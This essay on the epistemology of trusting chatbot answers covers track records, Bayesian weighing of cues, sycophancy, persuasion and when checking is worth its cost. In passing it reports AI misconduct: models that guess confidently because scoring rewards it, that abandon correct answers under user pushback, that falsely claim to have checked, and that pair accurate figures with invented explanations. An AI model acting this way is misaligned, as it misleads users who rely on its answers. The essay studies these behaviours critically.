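Kalai and colleagues explain the errors that begin in pretraining by comparing the task of writing true statements with the task of sorting statements into true and false. A model that cannot tell a true statement of someone's birthday from a false one cannot reliably avoid writing a false one. They conclude that hallucinations begin as ordinary classification errors and need no special explanation.

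Scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know" keeps models guessing, so "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing the scoring of the tests that dominate public rankings instead of adding new tests for hallucination. This makes sense, since a developer could do well on a new test and still have a reason to encourage guessing on all the others.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar incentive in training from human ratings. Raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, so a plausible made-up answer can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. The paper argues that the problem gets worse when another language model does the grading.

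Anthropic's reported results for its Mythos 5.1 model fit this explanation. On closed-book questions, the model declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones, but its net score is slightly lower. If that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, roughly half of the extra answers were wrong. We would expect this from more guessing, but it doesn't show that scoring caused the change.

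Refusals have also become rare in chatbots that search. The EBU recorded 17 in 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. It also cites NewsGuard, which found that chatbots failed to respond to 31% of its questions in August 2024 and to none a year later. NewsGuard links this drop to the arrival of web search, so scoring is probably not the only cause. The figures support DuVall's point about uninformative replies, at least for chatbots that search.

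### Which questions a record covers

Suppose someone has found a chatbot reliable on common painkillers and now wants to ask it about a herbal remedy. Whether the chatbot's record on painkillers helps her depends on the reference class, the group of questions similar enough that success on some is evidence about the others. This is how Buijsman's problem of choosing the range over which to measure reliability arises in practice.

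The EBU's results varied widely between questions put to the same chatbots in the same few weeks. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Chatbots did worse on fast-moving stories, complicated sequences of events and questions that mixed fact with opinion. But even on the simple question of whether Türkiye is in the EU, 18% of answers had a significant problem.

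Rare topics are another danger. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models are more likely to make things up about concepts that are rarer in their training data. This is hard to measure because testers often lack reliable answers to compare against. *PhantomBench* instead asks about concepts its designers invented, so any description of them as real must be false. Models behaved much the same way with these as with rare real concepts. The paper emphasizes the risk in medicine and law, where rare terms are common and people ask because they don't know the subject themselves.

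A chatbot's track record on one kind of question may not carry over to another kind, even on the same subject. University College London researchers tested 33 models on climate change for UNESCO and presented the results in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*, the models answered straightforward questions about climate science correctly about 90% of the time. When they had to judge whether new evidence supported or contradicted a claim, even the strongest were right only 71% to 77% of the time.

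Policy questions produced a larger gap. *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), a Russian press report, puts accuracy at 72% to 89% when models predicted whether a single policy, such as a ban on building nuclear power stations, would increase or reduce warming. When the question combined two policies, accuracy was 33.8% according to IBTimes UK, which the Russian report describes as no better than guessing. A user who asked about each policy separately could have seen a good track record and then received a nearly worthless answer about the two together.

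Accuracy also varied by language, averaging 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili, and the same model gave different answers to nearly half the questions depending on the language. A track record also may not apply to an answer the user has disputed. When users kept disputing correct answers, the accuracy of the 15 models in that experiment fell by more than 30 percentage points. Most of those that gave way did so at the first mild objection.

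### What twenty correct answers show

Suppose the user with the sore back checks 20 of a chatbot's answers about common medicines and finds them all correct. If the chatbot's error rate on such questions is *e* and its errors are independent, the probability of 20 correct answers in a row is (1 − *e*)^20. That probability is about 5% if the error rate is 14%, and lower if the error rate is higher. Statisticians therefore call 14% the 95% upper bound on the error rate. After *n* checks without an error, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* once *n* reaches about 20.

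| Answers checked, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

In the Thai drug-information test, ChatGPT correctly answered all four questions about adverse effects, which is compatible with an error rate as high as 53%. The careful user who compared a dozen answers with printed leaflets can't rule out an error rate of 22%. To lower that upper bound to 1%, she would need about 300 checks without an error, far more than most people will ever make. A single error in 20 checks would raise the bound from 14% to about 22%.

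To get the best estimate of the chatbot's error rate, rather than an upper bound, the user must also take into account what error rates she thought likely before she started checking. If she thought every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that the next answer is wrong at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* answers, all correct. After 20 correct answers, that is about 4.5%.

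She may have better information to start from. Suppose a published test found a 20% error rate on similar questions, and she gives it as much weight as ten checks of her own that found two errors. After 20 correct answers, she has the equivalent of two errors in 30, or about 7%. She can therefore rationally be about 93% confident in the next answer, even though she hasn't ruled out an error rate of 14%.

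All these figures hold only if her next question resembles the ones she checked. If the 20 checks covered four topics, with five questions on each, and she wants a separate bound for each topic, each bound rises to 45%. Checks on the same topic as her question are more relevant, but she has fewer of them, and pooling all the topics may hide the one on which the chatbot fails.

The checks also have to be independent. Asking about ibuprofen and paracetamol in twenty different ways would show whether that answer is stable but would give her little evidence about other medicines. She must also recognise an error when she sees one. If she notices only half of the chatbot's errors, 20 apparently correct answers are compatible with an error rate of 28%.

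### When the chatbot changes

Anyone who relies on a track record also assumes that the same system will answer the next question. But a chatbot can keep its name when its developer replaces the model. Between the EBU's tests and mid-October 2025, the default model in the free version of ChatGPT changed from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5. Gemini's default was still 2.5 Flash. The EBU could list only an unnamed default for Copilot and Perplexity, so users may not be able to tell when the model has changed. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows the EBU's 2025 figures still in use in July 2026, when they were already poor evidence about ChatGPT.

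In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% in December 2024 to 25% in the 2025 study. The drop could be chance, since the earlier round had only 362 answers and the later one 237. Gemini improved from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve. The BBC had also used paid versions of some chatbots in the earlier round and free versions of all of them in the later one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updates.

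Developers' reports show that a newer model is not always less likely to mislead. Anthropic describes its Sonnet 5 model as "markedly improved" on hallucination compared with Sonnet 4.6, but Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers than Mythos 5 when answering without outside sources.

Earlier checks still count after an update, since a developer usually builds successive models in similar ways. But they should count for less, and no formula determines how much less. If the user decides that her 20 checks of the old version are worth ten of the new one, her upper bound on the error rate rises from 14% to 26%. She can lower it again by checking the new version's answers, preferably including some to questions that were difficult for the old version.

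Companies can also fix the particular answers that testers found wrong. After NPR shared failed searches with Microsoft, those searches no longer produced an AI summary, and Google reported that it had updated some of its responses. This helps anyone who asks those questions. But if NPR repeated its 30 questions, the companies could score better without improving on similar questions that nobody had reported.

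### Private records and published tests

A user's own record of a chatbot's answers covers the questions she actually asks, in her language and on the version she uses. But it is usually small and includes only answers she can check. Magnus warned that a chatbot tested on what the user already knows may become unreliable just where her knowledge ends. Someone who can confirm 20 answers about common painkillers probably can't confirm one about a rare interaction between two prescription drugs.

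Published tests can use thousands of answers and expert raters, and the better ones show where the errors are. Relying on them means taking the testers' word, which a local reductionist would allow, but a user should still consider who ran the test. Broadcasters have a stake in showing that chatbots handle news badly, and developers in showing that their models are accurate. Anthropic's admission that Mythos 5.1 gives more wrong answers than its predecessor is more credible because it counts against the company's product.

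The two kinds of record work best together. A published test can show that a chatbot has trouble with recent changes, local rules and rare topics, and a user can check a few answers herself to see whether her version still does.

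## Whether the answer itself shows that it is reliable

A user can learn from a chatbot's track record how often it is right about common medicines, but not whether the reply on her screen is right. For that, she needs a cue in the reply itself. A local reductionist can treat a cue as evidence for the reply if the cue is more common in true answers than in false ones. An anti-reductionist lets users trust a reply without such evidence but expects them to notice defeaters, such as a cue that is more common in false answers. Both views therefore require true and false answers to differ in ways that users can see.

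### How much a cue is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a cue is evidence of whether an answer is true. It is the share of true answers that have the cue divided by the share of false answers that have it. A cue with a ratio above 1 is evidence for the answer, a cue with a ratio below 1 is evidence against it, and a cue with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer with the cue is true. If a share *p* of a chatbot's answers are true, and the cue appears in a share *t* of the true answers and a share *f* of the false ones, that probability is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The rule is simpler in terms of odds, because seeing the cue multiplies the odds that the answer is true by the likelihood ratio, *t*/*f*.

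Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are true, and 95% of the true answers and 80% of the false ones sound fluent. Then 855 true answers and 80 false ones sound fluent, so a user who reads a fluent answer should be about 91% confident in it, barely more than the 90% she started with. If another cue appears in 90% of true answers and 20% of false ones, then 810 true answers and 20 false ones have it, and a user who sees it should be about 98% confident.

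Only 45 true answers and 20 false ones lack the fluent tone, so a clumsy answer should lower her confidence to about 69%. Fluency therefore gives her almost no reason to believe an answer, though its absence would be a useful warning.

Users can multiply the likelihood ratios of several cues only if the cues are independent among true answers and among false ones. Polish, length and firm wording are not three separate pieces of evidence if the same training produced all three.

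### Fluency and length

The fluency percentages above are invented, but a cue that nearly every answer has can't do much to separate true answers from false ones. Length is easier to study. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States questions with a chatbot's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer), which participants could not see.

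The participants' estimates were further from the models' real accuracy than the models' internal confidence was, a difference the researchers call the calibration gap. The researchers also found a discrimination gap, meaning that the participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, while the participants' estimates were higher for it only about 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

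Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when the reply included no reasons, a difference too small to matter.

The study used models that are now old and deliberately included many difficult questions, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone with a fair idea of how chatbots do on ordinary questions would have looked overconfident in the models on this set. The discrimination gap is harder to explain away, because it doesn't depend on how accurate people expected the chatbot to be overall. The models contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their ordinary replies didn't include it.

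### Hedges and firm wording

Hedges could convey that information. When Steyvers and colleagues had models write "I am not sure" or "I am sure", people adjusted their confidence accordingly. The researchers then looked only at the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, and both gaps narrowed. So people can use hedges well if chatbots hedge when their internal confidence is low.

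A chatbot's answer often doesn't show whether it is reliable. In Sadi and colleagues' data, hedges were about 0.45 times as common in right answers as in wrong ones. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, a hedge should therefore lower a user's confidence to about 80%. Answers without a hedge were only about 1.2 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, so the lack of a hedge should raise confidence only to about 91%. A hedge is therefore worth noticing, but the lack of one is only slightly more informative than a fluent tone.

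Firm wording is a slightly better sign of accuracy in some models. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models express certainty or uncertainty in each answer to an exam question. GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its most firmly worded English answers, compared with a baseline of about 19% on the English questions, so the odds that a firmly worded answer was right were roughly twice the baseline odds. In Mandarin, 18% of its firmly worded answers were wrong. In the two Llama models, firm wording made no significant difference to accuracy.

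In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether a user could learn what a particular chatbot means by "probably", as she would with a friend. For 13 models and 11 sets of questions, they estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the question again several times and counting how many new answers contradicted it. They then averaged the confidence for each hedge. The averages were fairly stable within one set of questions but shifted between sets, and different hedges often stood for nearly the same confidence. For most models, the expressions ranked in a similar order from one set to the next, but largely because unhedged sentences ranked highest. Without those sentences, the ranking was usually much less consistent.

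A model's hedging can also depend on the role it is given. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) put the same 250 trivia questions to commercial models in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Depending on the model and role, the hedges ranged from appearing on exactly the incorrect answers to appearing on the correct ones. People also hedge out of politeness or self-protection, but their listeners usually know something about their situation. A chatbot user may not know what instructions the deployer has given the model.

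AI answers also rarely contain hedges, probably because raters tend to prefer confident answers. Developers use reward models to stand in for human raters, and Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which these models scored plain statements higher than hedged ones.

### Stated percentages

A user can also ask a chatbot how sure it is. A chatbot's percentages are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are right. They discriminate if right answers get higher percentages than wrong ones. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time and always says "80%" is perfectly calibrated, but its percentages don't help the user pick out the wrong answers.

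ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models for an answer and a percentage on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were nearly impossible, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The researchers used the Brier score, the average of (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses among four options and always says "25%" would score 0.1875.

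Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, scoring 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five models did worse than the guesser. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored about 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence for every question. Its actual score was better, so its percentages helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

A model's stated confidence can be informative even when it is badly calibrated. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports how well models could name the author of a text. Gemini 4 Argon was right in 14.8% of its answers, while its stated confidence averaged 22.3%. Yet when its stated confidence was 25% or more, it was right 52.6% of the time, so confidence that high raised the odds of a correct answer about sixfold. The corresponding increase for GPT-6.1 Sol was about ninefold.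 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was far more overconfident, with an average confidence of 43% and an accuracy of 5%.

Two models can state the same confidence but differ in how often they are right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a chart-reading quiz in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both claimed about 98% confidence on average. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. The quiz had only 34 underlying questions, but a difference of this size would matter to anyone who relied on the stated 98%.

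Stated confidence can also mean different things from one model on different tasks. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a version of the same model choose 100 unsolved mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. On average it gave itself a 62% chance of success, but it succeeded about 10% of the time. Its good calibration on portraits did not carry over to the conjectures. However, predicting whether one can solve a research problem is harder than judging an answer one has already given, so this result is not a guide to everyday questions.

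When a chatbot says it is "95% sure" of an answer about ibuprofen and aspirin, that percentage is useful evidence only if someone has tested the model's percentages on similar questions. Without such a test, a high percentage deserves little weight, though a low one is still a reason to look further.

### Links and quotations

A link gives a user evidence in two stages, first when she sees it and again when she opens it. Suppose 95% of true answers and 70% of false ones come with a link. Seeing one should raise her confidence only from 90% to about 92%. Suppose she then opens the link and finds a reputable, up-to-date page that makes the same claim, which happens with 85% of true answers and 5% of false ones. This result is 17 times as likely with a true answer as with a false one, so it should raise her confidence from 90% to over 99%. If the page doesn't support the claim, her confidence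 should fall to about 59%.

These percentages are also invented, but the sourcing problems the EBU found show why the second stage matters. The page must also be current, unlike the 2006 article Copilot cited about bird flu.

Chatbots can also attribute real text to the wrong source, or invented text to a real one. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which chatbots had to identify the news article an extract came from. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

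Sánchez proposes that every claim in an answer have its own "receipt", a pointer to the specific evidence for it. He describes a case in which Anthropic's Fable 5 model combined accurate tables of numbers with invented explanations. This is a single case, but it illustrates the general risk that someone who checks two figures and finds them correct will wrongly conclude that the paragraph around them is sound.

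People don't necessarily check an answer more when its uncertain parts are marked. In an experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking individual words or pieces of words made people agree with the AI more without helping them spot errors. Marking uncertain relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, possibly because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

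### Shown reasoning

Many chatbots show reasons or intermediate steps with their answers. A reader who knows the subject can check these for mistakes, and finding one gives her a reason to stop trusting the answer. Other readers can judge only whether the reasoning sounds sensible.

The explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were of little use to participants, most of whom lacked specialist knowledge. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded each model's answer and then asked it to explain that answer, so it argued for its wrong answers as well as its right ones. When participants rejected the model's answer and chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

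A chatbot's confidence in its own explanation may not help either. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models reported about 94% confidence on average, however good their explanations were. Today's reasoning models usually work through a problem before they answer, so results from older models that explained themselves afterwards may not apply. But even if this work improves the answer, a plausible chain of steps doesn't show that a particular answer is right. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score improved from its low to its standard reasoning setting, but not from standard to high.

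### Repeated questions, second opinions and assurances

The chatbot gave three different titles for Kalai's dissertation, so even a user who didn't know the real title could have seen that at least two were wrong. Contradictory answers are a strong reason to doubt them, provided that the questions were the same and the facts haven't changed in between.

Agreement is harder to interpret because its value depends on how often the chatbot repeats wrong answers. Suppose it repeats a right answer 95% of the time. If it repeats wrong answers only 30% of the time, one repetition should raise a user's confidence from 90% to about 97%. But if the chatbot has learned a common misconception, it may repeat the wrong answer 90% of the time, and the user's confidence should stay at about 90%. Asking again is therefore better at exposing random guesses than stable errors.

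Asking again in a new conversation is a better test than asking in the same one, where the model computes its next reply partly from its earlier one. Asking a different model is better still, but only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Models learn from overlapping text and may find the same web pages. In Full Fact's test, a user who compared two chatbots could have found that both gave the same wrong year for England's last football trophy.

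A chatbot's assurance that it has checked its answer is much weaker evidence, as the lawyer in Magnus's example found out. If a chatbot says "yes, I checked" equally often when its answer is true and when it is false, the assurance has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence that the answer is true.

### Agreement with the user

People often find an answer more convincing when it matches what they already think. With chatbots, such agreement is a poor guide to reliability because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not she is right.

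Suppose the user with the sore back asks neutrally whether she can take two medicines together, and the chatbot says "yes" in 98% of cases where the combination is safe and 10% of cases where it isn't. A "yes" is then 9.8 times as likely if the combination is safe as if it isn't. If she instead writes "I'm sure these are fine together, aren't they?", the chatbot might say "yes" in 98% of safe cases and 60% of unsafe ones. The ratio drops to about 1.6 because the chatbot often agrees with her even when she is wrong. A "no" to this leading question would be strong evidence against her view. If she was 90% confident before asking, her confidence should fall to about 31%.

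In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk 16 models out of well-established facts without offering any evidence. Some models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the researchers told them that they were friends and that friends trust each other. Some of the newer models held out for longer. The researchers were looking for pressure that worked, so their examples don't show how often models give way to ordinary users. The University College London tests, in which accuracy fell sharply once users disputed correct answers, are better evidence of that.

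### Persuasiveness

Being persuaded by an answer can also feel like evidence that it is reliable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue about political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive, but it also made some of them less accurate. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

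It seems likely that the models persuaded people by making many claims, and that errors increased along with the number of claims. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later study, supports this. It found that AI systems changed more minds than elite debaters did, but lost their advantage over coached debaters when limited to a person's message length and writing speed. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect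 one).

Both studies instructed their models to persuade people about politics, which differs from answering a question about painkillers. The average change in attitude also fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But the participants' failure to sense inaccuracy still gives users a reason to doubt their instincts. A user will probably find a reply that gives ten reasons for taking ibuprofen with aspirin more convincing than one that gives a single reason, and she may be no more likely to notice if the reasons are false.

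### The cues compared

The table ranks the cues from most to least useful to someone who doesn't know the subject. Where it gives a ratio, the cue is more informative the further that ratio is from 1.

| Cue | What it is worth | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Linked page that the user opens and that supports the claim | High, if the page is reputable and current | Argument, and the EBU's findings on sourcing |
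| Contradictory answers to the same question | High, as a warning | Argument and examples |
| Stated percentage | Ratios of about 6 and 9 for two models on one task; unreliable without a test on similar questions | Experiments, including ffrench-Constant and colleagues |
| Hedge | Ratio of about 0.45, as a warning | Sadi and colleagues; Liu and Cohan found that meanings shift between tasks |
| Firm wording | Ratio of about 2 for GPT-4o in English, about 1 for two Llama models | Rathi and colleagues |
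| Same answer again, or from another model | Low to moderate, depending on whether errors repeat | Argument and examples |
| Shown reasoning | Low for non-experts | Steyvers and colleagues, with older models |
| Unopened link | Low | Argument, and the EBU's findings on sourcing |
| Fluency, length or lack of a hedge | Close to none | Steyvers and colleagues on length; Sadi and colleagues on hedges |
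| Assurance that the chatbot has checked | Close to none | Argument and one court case |
| Agreement with the user's stated view | Low, and easy to overrate | Sokol and colleagues; the University College London tests |
| Persuasiveness | None, and sometimes a sign of lower accuracy | Experiments on political persuasion |

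## How much checking rationality requires

Even when a user reads these cues well, an answer may be wrong, so she has to decide whether to check it. Asking the chatbot would save her little time if she verified every answer, and verifying only the suspicious-looking ones would miss the many wrong answers that look right. Under either policy, she would also be deciding without considering how much harm a mistake would do her or how much effort a check would take.

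### Weighing a check against a mistake

Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, which she estimates from the chatbot's track record and any cues in the reply. Let *L* be the loss if she acts on a wrong answer, *c* the cost of checking, and *d* the chance that a check catches an error.

If she acts without checking, her expected loss, meaning her average loss over many similar cases, is (1 − *p*)*L*. If she checks, she pays *c* whatever happens, and she still suffers the loss when the answer is wrong and the check misses it. Her expected loss is then *c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*. The difference between the two is (1 − *p*)*dL* − *c*, so she should check when

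(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*.

This assumes that catching an error saves her the whole loss and that checking never leads her to reject a correct answer. If checking sometimes does, she should add the average loss from those false alarms to *c*.

Suppose a woman who takes daily aspirin asks a chatbot whether yoghurt can replace buttermilk in pancakes, and then whether she can take ibuprofen with her aspirin. She is 95% confident in both answers. A wrong answer about the pancakes would waste £3 of ingredients. If acting on a wrong answer about the medicines carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a heart attack, and she valued avoiding one at £1 million, her expected loss would be £1,000. All these figures are invented.

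| | Pancakes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the answer is right (*p*) | 95% | 95% |
| Chance a check catches an error (*d*) | 90% | 90% |
| Loss from acting on an error (*L*) | £3 | £1,000 |
| Cost of checking (*c*) | 50p | £5 |
| Expected saving from a check | about 14p | £45 |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |

The pancake answer would be worth checking only if she were less than about 81% confident in it, but she would need to be more than 99.4% confident in the answer about medicines to skip the call to the pharmacist. She can't decide whether to check either answer on suspicion alone. If the pancake answer contained a hedge, Sadi and colleagues' data suggest that her confidence should fall to about 90%, and a check still wouldn't be worth 50p. The answer about medicines is worth checking even if nothing about it looks wrong.

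The same calculation shows when to stop checking. Opening a link costs less than a phone call, so she should usually try it first. If a reputable page supports the answer, the likelihood ratio of 17 from the earlier example would raise her confidence from 95% to about 99.7%. Phoning the pharmacist as well would then save her less than £3 on average, so the £5 call would not be worth making.

A check that can't catch errors is useless even when the stakes are high, so asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" will seldom help. When she has no good check, she may do better not to rely on the answer, and could instead use a hot-water bottle until the pharmacy opens.

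### How small risks add up

If an answer contains 20 claims, each 95% likely to be true, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With as few as 14 such claims, at least one is more likely than not to be false. To be 95% confident that all 20 are true, a reader would need to be about 99.7% confident in each.

A user can be justified in believing each claim in a long answer without being justified in believing that the whole answer is correct. Philosophers call a version of this the preface paradox. An author has good reason to believe each statement in her book, but also good reason to write in the preface that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

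This doesn't always mean she should check more. Over 20 pancake questions, she would lose £3 on average by trusting the chatbot but spend £10 by checking every answer. So she shouldn't check, even though she will probably ruin at least one batch.

Accumulated error matters most when a single false claim spoils the whole. Suppose a lawyer's brief cites 20 cases that a chatbot found, each 95% likely to be real, and she will lose £1,000 if any of them is invented. She can check a citation for £25 and will always recognise an invented one. If she checks only one, she avoids the loss only if that case is invented and the other 19 are real, so the check saves her about £19 on average. Checking all 20 costs £500 but saves her about £640 on average. If she considered each citation separately, assuming she would leave the others unchecked, she would check none of them, so she should apply the rule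 to the brief as a whole.

Errors in a chatbot's answer may not be independent, because one misread page can produce several false claims. If errors tend to occur together, the average rate is still one in 20 claims, but more answers will have no errors and the rest will have several. Finding one error is then a reason to check the claims around it.

### Do the stakes affect belief or only action?

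The user was 95% confident in both the pancake answer and the medicine answer, but only the medicine answer was worth checking. Philosophers disagree about whether the higher stakes also make it harder for her to be justified in believing that answer. The view that they do is called pragmatic encroachment.

Jason Stanley's *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) discusses a woman called Hannah who wants to pay in a cheque on a Friday afternoon. The queue is long, and she remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If nothing depends on the cheque, she seems to know that the bank will be open tomorrow. If she needs the money in time to make an important payment, she seems not to know it, though her memory is the same.

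Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath had defended a general principle behind such cases in 2002. They held that a person is justified in believing something only if it is rational for her to choose as if it were true. It would not be rational for the user to take ibuprofen with her aspirin without checking, so on this principle she is not justified in believing the two are safe together. Her sister, who takes no medicines and reads the same reply out of curiosity, might be justified in believing it.

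Opponents find this result odd, since both sisters have the same evidence. They would say the user may believe the answer but shouldn't act on it yet. The rule for checking fits this view, because higher stakes raise *L* but don't change *p*. A calibrated user should be 95% confident in the answer, whether the question is about pancakes or her heart.

A defender of encroachment can accept that point about confidence and reply that belief takes more than confidence. Someone who believes an answer treats the question as closed, and a person reaching for the phone does not. If so, the stakes can affect whether she should believe the answer without affecting how confident she should be. Both sides can then agree that she should phone, but if she doesn't, one side finds fault with her belief and the other only with her action.

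### Replacing one's own judgement or weighing it

A user may already have her own opinion. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that the fact that an authority believes something should replace your other reasons on the question, rather than be added to them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this view, called preemptionism, to AI and explains its main support, the track-record argument. If a source is reliably better than you at a kind of question, you will be right most often by adopting its answers, and mixing in your own judgement risks making you less accurate.

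Suppose a chatbot is right about 95% of yes-or-no questions on medicines, a user's own guesses are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 32% of the questions, and the chatbot will be right in about 89% of those. If she always sides with the chatbot, she will be right 95% of the time. If she follows her own guess in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right 82.5% of the time.

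So she should accept the chatbot's answer even when she disagrees with it. But her guess should still affect her confidence, which should fall from 95% to 89% if they disagree and rise to about 98% if they agree. If she ignored her guess after a disagreement, she would put the chance of an error at 5% when it was 11%, and would undervalue checking the answer by more than half.

Lange also rejects preemptionism, for different reasons. Authorities can miss things that a layperson knows, and he thinks the danger is greater with AI because users may assume that a successful system has already taken their reasons into account. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an opaque system's diagnosis may also be left with no reasons she understands. He proposes instead that users treat an AI authority's output as part of their total evidence. He thinks they should defer to it by default, but withhold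 or reconsider their trust if the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or they have relevant information that the system plausibly did not consider.

In practice, this is close to preemptionism with a list of exceptions, but the exceptions are useful. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen helps a sore back, without mentioning that she takes aspirin, and it says yes. She has relevant information that the chatbot lacked. Lange suggests that she can give it that information or weigh the information herself. Because chatbots tend to agree with users, she should ask neutrally whether the aspirin makes a difference.

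Whether a chatbot counts as an authority depends partly on the definition. According to Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Rico Hauswald would count anything that indicates the truth strongly enough that a person should believe accordingly. Bell objects that this reduces authority to mere reliability, since a tree's rings would then be an authority on its age. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise and oppose the idea that people would be obliged to rely on a highly accurate one. But the track-record argument applies to any source that is more reliable than the user on the question at hand, even if it lacks expertise. Tree rings, for example, are more reliable than most people's guesses about a tree's age.

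Lange thinks that few current systems meet the requirements and that some narrow medical-imaging systems come closest. The user of a general-purpose chatbot has to judge, for each kind of question, whether it is more reliable than she is. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) points to a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing what it says because it is an authority. Even a committed preemptionist therefore needs her own judgement to decide when to defer.

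### Deferring to a system one cannot follow

People often defer to experts whose reasoning they couldn't follow. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, uses this practice as a model for opaque AI, meaning systems that reach answers in ways people cannot trace. She starts from the philosopher John Hardwig's argument that laypeople can have good reason to believe an expert even if they couldn't do the reasoning or assess the evidence themselves. Patients trust doctors largely because medical boards certify them and can withdraw their licences.

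Ross admits that AI has no comparable history of certification. She suggests that the best substitute may be to build several independent models, with different designs and training data, and see whether they reach the same answer. Comparing two chatbots is only a weak version of this test, since both chatbots can make the same mistakes.

For decisions that could seriously affect people's welfare, Ross asks whether a transparent process could do the job equally well. If not, she asks whether the benefits of success outweigh both the harm of failure and the harm of not doing the task at all. She wrote this for decisions about where to use AI, such as in medicine or food production, but it also helps with the medicine question. The user can get at least as good an answer from a leaflet that gives its reasons, so they have little reason to depend on an opaque one. The case for an opaque system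 is stronger when it can find patterns in scans that no person or simpler program could find in time.

### When nobody can do the sums

One objection to the rule for checking is that people cannot use it. Few users know how often a chatbot is right about drug interactions, and most would struggle to put a price on a heart attack. Deciding whether to check could also take longer than checking. Ross acknowledges a similar problem with her own guidelines, which she calls vague. She says that people must use judgement when costs and benefits have no common measure.

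But the user often doesn't need precise figures. In the medicine case, the expected saving was nine times the cost of the call, so she should still phone even if she had overestimated the loss eightfold. She needs exact figures only when the expected saving is close to the cost of checking, and then the wrong choice is, on average, only slightly worse than the right one.

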